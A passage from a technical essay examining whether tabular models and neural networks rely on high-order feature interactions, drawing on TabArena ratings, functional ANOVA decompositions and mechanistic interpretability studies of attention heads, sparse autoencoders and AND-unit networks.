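| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | no fixed cap | 1,673 | 9% |

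Well-tuned deep networks beat explainable boosting machines (EBMs) about four times out of five. EBMs do better against ordinary networks, and ranked between two standard fully connected networks on the 2025 leaderboard.

Elo ratings show how often one model beats another but not by how much. A model that is slightly worse on every data set would lose every comparison. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the average gain from switching to the best model for each data set. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives September figures of 14.3% for RealMLP and 16.4% for LightGBM. Without tuning or ensembling, these models drop by 226 to 257 Elo points, and their improvability rises by four to six percentage points. The EBM's 241-point gap to RealMLP might therefore correspond to about five percentage points of improvability, but this is a guess, because Prior Labs' table has no row for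 EBMs.

Improvability can exaggerate small differences too. On two data sets, one about contaminated hazelnut spread and one about bankruptcies, the compared models ranked positive cases above negative ones more than 99.7% of the time. Cutting the remaining error from 0.3% to 0.2% would count as an improvement of a third.

The best models, tabular foundation models, have moved further ahead since June. They are transformers pre-trained largely on synthetic tables, and they take the labelled rows of a new data set as context and predict the rest without further training. TabPFN-3.5 had a rating of 1,866 in September, compared with 1,474 for RealMLP. By the end of October the leaderboard had 99 entries, and the new foundation model in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked eleventh, even though it was 50 points ahead of TabPFN-3. Ratings change as models join the leaderboard, so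 the EBM's June rating cannot be compared directly with these later ones.

### How much of the gap comes from order

The 241-point gap between EBMs and RealMLP can't be attributed to high-order interactions alone, because the two models differ in many other ways, some of which matter just as much. Tuning and ensembling raise RealMLP's own rating by 257 points without changing the interaction orders it can represent. Random forests have no cap on interaction order and still rank below EBMs.

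The gap between EBMs and foundation models is even harder to attribute to interaction order. In June, TabPFN-3 was rated 401 points above EBMs, but 160 of those points separate it from RealMLP, and neither TabPFN-3 nor RealMLP limits interaction order. Cheng and colleagues also found that changing only the synthetic tables used for pre-training raised their model's rating on regression tasks by 228 points. Much of the foundation models' lead probably comes from better assumptions about what typical tables look like. Those might include better assumptions about which interactions are likely, but the ratings cannot show whether they do.

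Two models with the same interaction terms can perform differently. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) gave the same selected interactions to an EBM and to PyGAM, a program that fits smooth curves. PyGAM did worse on all three error measures.

A fairer test would change only the limit on interaction order. A sum of decision trees with a depth of at most two is a pairwise model, so comparing LightGBM restricted to such trees with ordinary LightGBM, after equal tuning, would isolate the effect of that limit. TabArena's list of models does not include the restricted version.

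The EBM entry may also depart slightly from a strictly pairwise model. If the ensemble averages the probabilities from several EBMs, its log odds are not an exact sum of functions of one or two features. The leaderboard doesn't list how many pairs the EBMs use.

### Data sets where the gap disappears

Restricted models do much better in some other comparisons. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* used a tabular foundation model to choose interactions for simpler models. On regression tasks from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), an EBM with just four of these interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost. With ten features, such a model would have 14 terms and a constant. Some of the chosen interactions involve more than two features, and the paper reports that these improve predictions. The result therefore supports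 sparsity more clearly than it supports limiting interactions to pairs. Average ranks, like Elo ratings, don't show how large the differences in performance are.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets, using 68,500 model runs. It concludes that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is compatible with TabArena's ratings, because an EBM that beats a given rival on only a fifth of data sets is still the better choice on those.

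Much larger but less controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets and found that neither type of model consistently did better on the most common measures. The GAMs in such papers often have no interaction terms, which makes them more restricted than EBMs. Networks tended to do better on data sets with more rows and more features, though this advantage narrowed over time. Most of the networks were standard fully connected ones, and many papers did not fully report the networks' size. Given how much RealMLP gains from tuning, some of these ties may reflect weak networks rather than simple tasks.

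*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable models on 137 regression and 79 classification tasks from PMLB. EBMs were consistently strong on regression. On classification, most of the methods performed similarly, although they included logistic regression, decision trees and a method that copies the labels of the most similar rows. If a deep network matched an EBM on a task where such different models perform similarly, that would be little evidence about interaction order.

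### What a task needs and what a network uses

When a pairwise model performs as well as a deep network, the available data can be predicted about as well without higher-order interactions. The network may still use them, since two classifiers that are each right on 80% of rows can disagree on as many as 40%. Erickson and colleagues found that an ensemble of all the models in TabArena beat every individual model, which would be hard to explain if the strong models computed nearly the same function.

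Noisy labels make differences between models hard to detect. If 70% of the variance in an outcome is unpredictable, even a perfect model reaches an R² of only 0.30. If third-order terms account for a tenth of the predictable variance, a pairwise model can reach 0.27. Its typical error would be only about 2% larger than the perfect model's, which is easy to miss on a small test set. A network could therefore use third-order terms heavily and gain almost nothing in measured accuracy.

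Small samples favour simple models even when the true function is complex. For example, 20 independent yes-or-no features form 1,140 triples. If the noise has a variance of 1, estimating an effect for every triple from n rows adds about 1,140/n to the average squared error, which is 0.11 for 10,000 rows and 0.011 for 100,000. If the triples together contribute a variance of 0.05, leaving them out improves predictions for the smaller data set and worsens them for the larger one. A method that picks out the few important triples adds less error, but it needs enough data to find them. This could explain why Doohan and colleagues found that networks do better on larger data sets. Dropout weakens high-order interactions, so networks trained with it may also stay closer to a pairwise model than necessary.

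The choice of columns also affects the order of interactions a task needs. For example, body-mass index is a single feature if the table lists it, but an interaction between two features if the table lists only height and weight. People often choose columns that are informative individually, so tabular tasks may need fewer interactions than tasks that start from raw measurements, such as pixels. TabArena also excludes data generated by a deterministic function and most data that come from images or text. This makes it a more realistic test of tabular prediction, but removes many of the tasks where high-order interactions would be easiest to detect.

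### Decomposing the trained model

To find out what a network does, researchers have to fit the simple model to the network's outputs instead of the labels. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) does this for tabular data with a method that works on any trained model, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees. The method runs the model on a sample of rows and estimates its functional ANOVA components by least squares. In the data sets and model types tested, single-feature and pairwise components often captured most of the variance in the model's outputs.

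This is the most direct evidence here that trained tabular models are mostly low-order, and the measurement doesn't use labels. But an approximation that explains most of the variance can still have large errors. Even an R² of 0.8 would mean a typical error of 45% of the standard deviation of the model's outputs. Some of the unexplained variance may come from third- and higher-order interactions, and some from the limited set of curves used to estimate the components.

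Correlated features can increase the share of variance attributed to lower-order components. In this decomposition, each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features, so any variation that lower-order components can predict is assigned to them. Suppose a model outputs the product x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the features are independent, this is a pure third-order function. If x₂ and x₃ agree in 90% of rows and x₁ is independent of both, then x₂x₃ is usually +1 and the output usually equals x₁. The first-order component is then 0.8x₁, which accounts for 64% of the variance, even though the model still multiplies all three features in every row.

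To split a network into components, *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) trains it so that its mixed partial derivative, taken once with respect to every feature, fits the data. The averages that define the components can then be calculated with a formula instead of approximated numerically. Because the method requires this training, it cannot show which interaction orders an existing network such as RealMLP uses.

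As in the theory of Boolean functions, "order" here describes a function over a whole data set, not over one input and its masked versions. The two senses are closely related when features are independent. In that case, the functional ANOVA applies the AND formula to the model's average output given the visible features, averaging over the other features instead of setting them to a baseline.

A pairwise model has no interactions among three or more features, even on masked versions of real rows, when measured on the scale where its terms are added. A deep network that resembles a pairwise model on real rows could still have interactions of any order on unrealistic masked ones, such as a six-year-old with an average adult's income.

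## Whether interactions describe the computation inside the network

Even a perfect description of a model's outputs does not show how the model produces them. Mechanistic interpretability studies this internal process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the field's aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across layers, and presents circuits as a way to make the causal links between components explicit. The claim that networks compute through interactions needs evidence about these internal workings.

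### One function computed in three ways

The scores for "never" and "fails" can come from very different computations. Let x₁ be 1 when "never" is visible and 0 when it is masked, and let x₂ be the same for "fails". Two formulas, each with one ReLU unit, give the scores from the first example (0, −1, −2 and 2):

−x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 + 5 max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The first formula's unit is active only when both words are visible, and the second formula's only when both are masked. A lookup table that stores the four scores is a third way to compute them. Identical outputs give all three systems the same interactions, but the systems differ once we set one internal part to zero and calculate the AND effects again:

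| System | Part set to zero | "never" | "fails" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | none | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| First formula | unit for both words visible | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Second formula | unit for both words masked | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Lookup table | entry for both words visible | −1 | −2 | 3 |

Only the first formula has a part that produces the whole pair effect and nothing else. Taking out the second formula's unit also removes the pair effect, but it makes both single-word effects positive.

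Trained networks can also reach similar results with different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2. Networks with similar structures used qualitatively different algorithms, depending on their width and attention strength. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

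Examining a network's internals may not give a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained networks on Boolean functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the tests for causal agreement with a single network.

### Interactions as a property of the whole network

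Zhang and colleagues describe interactions as "encoded by the entire ANN" in their August 2026 paper, and they do not claim that each interaction has its own neuron. They suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions transfer better.

That comparison is uneven because "never" is the same input unit for every language model, while a given neuron has no obvious counterpart in another network. If someone shuffles the neurons in a hidden layer and moves their connections with them, the network still computes in the same way and produces the same outputs. Every interaction therefore transfers perfectly, but a comparison of neurons by position finds little agreement. A fairer test would first match neurons by what they respond to, but the study's transfer experiments cover only interactions.

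Zhang and colleagues also expect similar patterns in other black-box systems, because their proof does not depend on a network's architecture. For the same reason, the proof cannot show how a system computes. It would also apply to a lookup table whose average outputs rise steadily and smoothly as more units become visible.

In their discussion section, they make a more modest claim, that the method projects a network's inference patterns onto interactions. On this view, interactions can be useful without matching any step inside the network. Zhang and colleagues hope that people will inspect and adjust networks at the level of interactions, which they call communicative learning. The difficulty of such adjustments would still depend on the network's mechanism. We can remove only the pair effect from the first formula by changing the 5 to 0, but in the second formula we would have to change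 all four numbers.

### Attention heads as units

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to study attention heads instead of words. These heads carry out attention in parallel within a layer. The researchers studied three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 heads, so each group had 96. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

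Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. The researchers then used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning they tried, these heads gave higher accuracy than the heads chosen by a linear model or the best of 5,000 random sets. This is good evidence that the heads' effects on accuracy are not simply additive.

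It is less clear where the interactions arise. Heads in the same layer do not receive one another's output, so any interaction between them must come from later processing or from the way accuracy is scored. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, and the lead is −1.5 without them. The model answers correctly only when both heads are active, even though their effects on the lead are additive. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would show how much of the increase with depth comes from scoring.

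Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for those they switched off. If the heads' contributions were otherwise additive, the scaling would create interactions that account for about 3% of the variance in a layer of 32 heads, which is too little to explain a large share of interactions. The results don't show which words the heads combine, because they measure interactions between heads, using a score averaged over many questions.

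More is known about the heads studied in GPT-2 small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applied the same alternating sum that defines AND effects to sets of these heads, using a task in which the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task, partly by disabling whole groups of heads.

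Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with outputs from a different prompt reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.8, while replacing the outputs of all 144 reduced it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit therefore increase this preference when the circuit is intact but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name. A head can therefore seem unimportant when tested alone because other heads perform the same function.

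These interactions are evidence about mechanism because the researchers intervened on the components themselves. But they show how heads depend on one another, not that a head computes an interaction between two words.

### A network built from AND units

Zhang's group has also built a network that does compute through AND interactions. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each neuron takes its inputs from a learned set of neurons in the block below and outputs zero if any of them outputs zero. A neuron therefore outputs zero if any input unit it depends on is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of all its neurons' outputs, so the AND effect of a set S is the total weighted output of the neurons that depend on exactly the units in S. Researchers can read these effects from a single run without masking anything.

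The main version for small colour photographs has ten blocks, each with 256 positions. All neurons at the same position in a block depend on the same set of input units, so the network can have at most 2,560 AND interactions. It classified 89.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 73.5% for the better of two ShapNets, earlier networks that also calculate Shapley values in one run. Chen and colleagues do not compare it with ordinary image classifiers, but the normally trained VGG-16 in Deng and colleagues' experiments reached 90.5%.

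This shows that a network with explicit AND units can work reasonably well, at least on small images, but not that it needs only low-order interactions. Each neuron depends on every input unit that affects the neurons feeding into it, so the order of its interactions can grow from block to block.

Ordinary neurons do not follow the same strict rule. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 2 when all three inputs are visible, 1 when any two are visible and 0 otherwise. Its AND effects are 1 for each pair and −1 for the triple, so a single neuron produces four interactions. Many neurons can also contribute to one interaction. We therefore cannot infer how many detectors a network has from its number of salient interactions.

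### Products of internal features

Other researchers look for interactions between a network's internal features. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of two or three features to this sum. For example, the product of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can represent Starbucks.

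Twelve tests on four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters compared PolySAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Single PolySAE features predicted a text's category better, with an average gain of about 8 points in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The strength of a product of two features was almost unrelated to how often they occurred together (correlation 0.06).

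These results don't establish that the language models combine features by multiplying them. Adding products reduced the error in reconstructing activations in only three of the 12 tests and increased it in seven. An ordinary autoencoder can give Starbucks its own feature, so descriptions with and without products may fit the activations about equally well. As with AND and OR lists, a good fit isn't enough to determine which description matches the mechanism.

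Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 towards combined concepts. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to its activations led it to complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Steering moved the target word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 combinations of prompts and concepts. Because they added only the directions of the two single features and left out the product term, the experiment supports PolySAE's single features more than its interactions.

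Attention contains clearer examples of products computed inside the network. The attention score between two positions is a sum of products, each multiplying a feature at one position by a feature at the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identified one pair of weight components whose interaction directs attention to recent words in several heads. Removing that interaction destroyed this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

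*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules in GPT-2 small, such as "this feature becomes active when one feature is present at one token and another is present at a second token." In the first layer, information from different tokens has not yet mixed, so such a rule can correspond to an interaction between two input tokens. In later layers, each feature may depend on many tokens, so a rule about two features could describe a high-order interaction in the input. Attention scores can also depend on many pairs of features at once, which makes simple rules harder to find.

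### Linking an input interaction to a component

The closest existing experiment traces input interactions through a network's layers. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, also from Zhang's group, kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. They then masked the input and extracted AND and OR interactions from each classifier's log odds. They used this method on image classifiers and on two BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews.

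Early and middle layers already contained most of the final interactions, along with many that the final output did not use. Later layers mainly removed these extra interactions. This suggests where information useful for the task becomes available, but a separately trained classifier may combine features that the network's later layers do not use. The experiment also locates interactions only by layer and does not test whether a particular head or neuron causes them.

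To make that link, researchers could measure an input interaction with a component active and again with it switched off. The difference,

I(S with the component on) − I(S with the component off),

equals the AND effect of S together with the component, if we treat the component as one more unit. For ten words and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, testing every head separately would take 1,024 × 145, or about 148,000, runs.

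If a head computes the interaction between two words, switching it off should greatly reduce that interaction and leave most others unchanged. The second formula shows why both checks matter. As with pruning, researchers would also need to compare the result with random disturbances that change the outputs by a similar amount. Backup heads can compensate for a disabled head, so the experiment should disable groups of heads as well as single ones.

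*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that disabling components during a normal run can't reveal every part of an OR relation between them. Restoring components during a corrupted run can, but it misses parts of AND relations, so a complete test would use both methods.

Researchers could get part of the answer without disabling any components, by recording the last-layer neurons during the usual 1,024 masked runs. When a network's score is a weighted sum of these neurons, each AND effect on the score is the same weighted sum of the AND effects on the neurons, as in HarsanyiNet. The recordings would therefore show whether an interaction comes from a few neurons or from thousands. No published study appears to have made this measurement, or to have disabled a component and then measured an input interaction again.
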